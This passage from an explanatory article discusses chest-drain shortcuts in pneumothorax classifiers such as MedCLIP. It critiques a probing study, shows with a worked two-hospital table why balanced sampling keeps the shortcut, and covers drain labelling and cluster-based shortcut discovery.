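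*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, by Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, found a much smaller gap for one of the six models. They left MedCLIP's image network unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its output to detect pneumothorax. The AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

The small gap doesn't show that MedCLIP is nearly free of the shortcut. Pedersen and colleagues appear to have compared patients with drains only to each other, and to have done the same for patients without drains. A drain can't help a model separate sick from healthy patients within either group, so a model could rely heavily on drains and still show a small gap.

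The drain labels are also a problem. For patients without a pneumothorax, the labels came from a detector that Sourget and colleagues had trained only on pneumothorax images. It found drains in 46% of the test images without a pneumothorax, which seems far too many. It also missed a drain in three of the five images that Pedersen and colleagues examined closely.

### Why equal sampling keeps a shared shortcut

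Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 X-rays, with 100 cases of pneumothorax at A and 50 at B. At both hospitals, 80% of patients with pneumothorax have a drain, as do 2% of the others. The table shows the probability of pneumothorax in images with and without a drain.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital B after discarding 500 healthy patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 82% | 68% | 82% |
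| Without a drain | 2.2% | 1.1% | 2.2% |

Domain-balanced sampling does not change the percentages at each hospital. Discarding healthy patients at B equalises prevalence, but a drain still raises the probability of pneumothorax, now from about 2% to 82% at both hospitals.

Methods that select features that are stable across hospitals would also keep the chest drain as a predictor of pneumothorax. Adding a third hospital that treats pneumothorax in the same way would only make the drain look more reliable.

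To weaken this shortcut, a developer has to balance drains across diagnoses, which requires labels showing which patients have drains. People without medical training can supply these labels. Two researchers in Cheplygina and colleagues' study, neither of them a doctor, studied guidelines and then labelled drains in thousands of NIH images. A detector trained on their labels had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.93 when tested against a radiologist's labels. But they labelled only images with a pneumothorax, and balancing also requires labels for patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax.

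Researchers can label a shortcut only after they notice it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find unnoticed shortcuts automatically by clustering the pneumothorax images according to the network's internal features and comparing error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. A radiologist would still have to look at the clusters and recognise what distinguishes them, and the method did not separate the relevant groups in a dataset of bone and joint X-rays.
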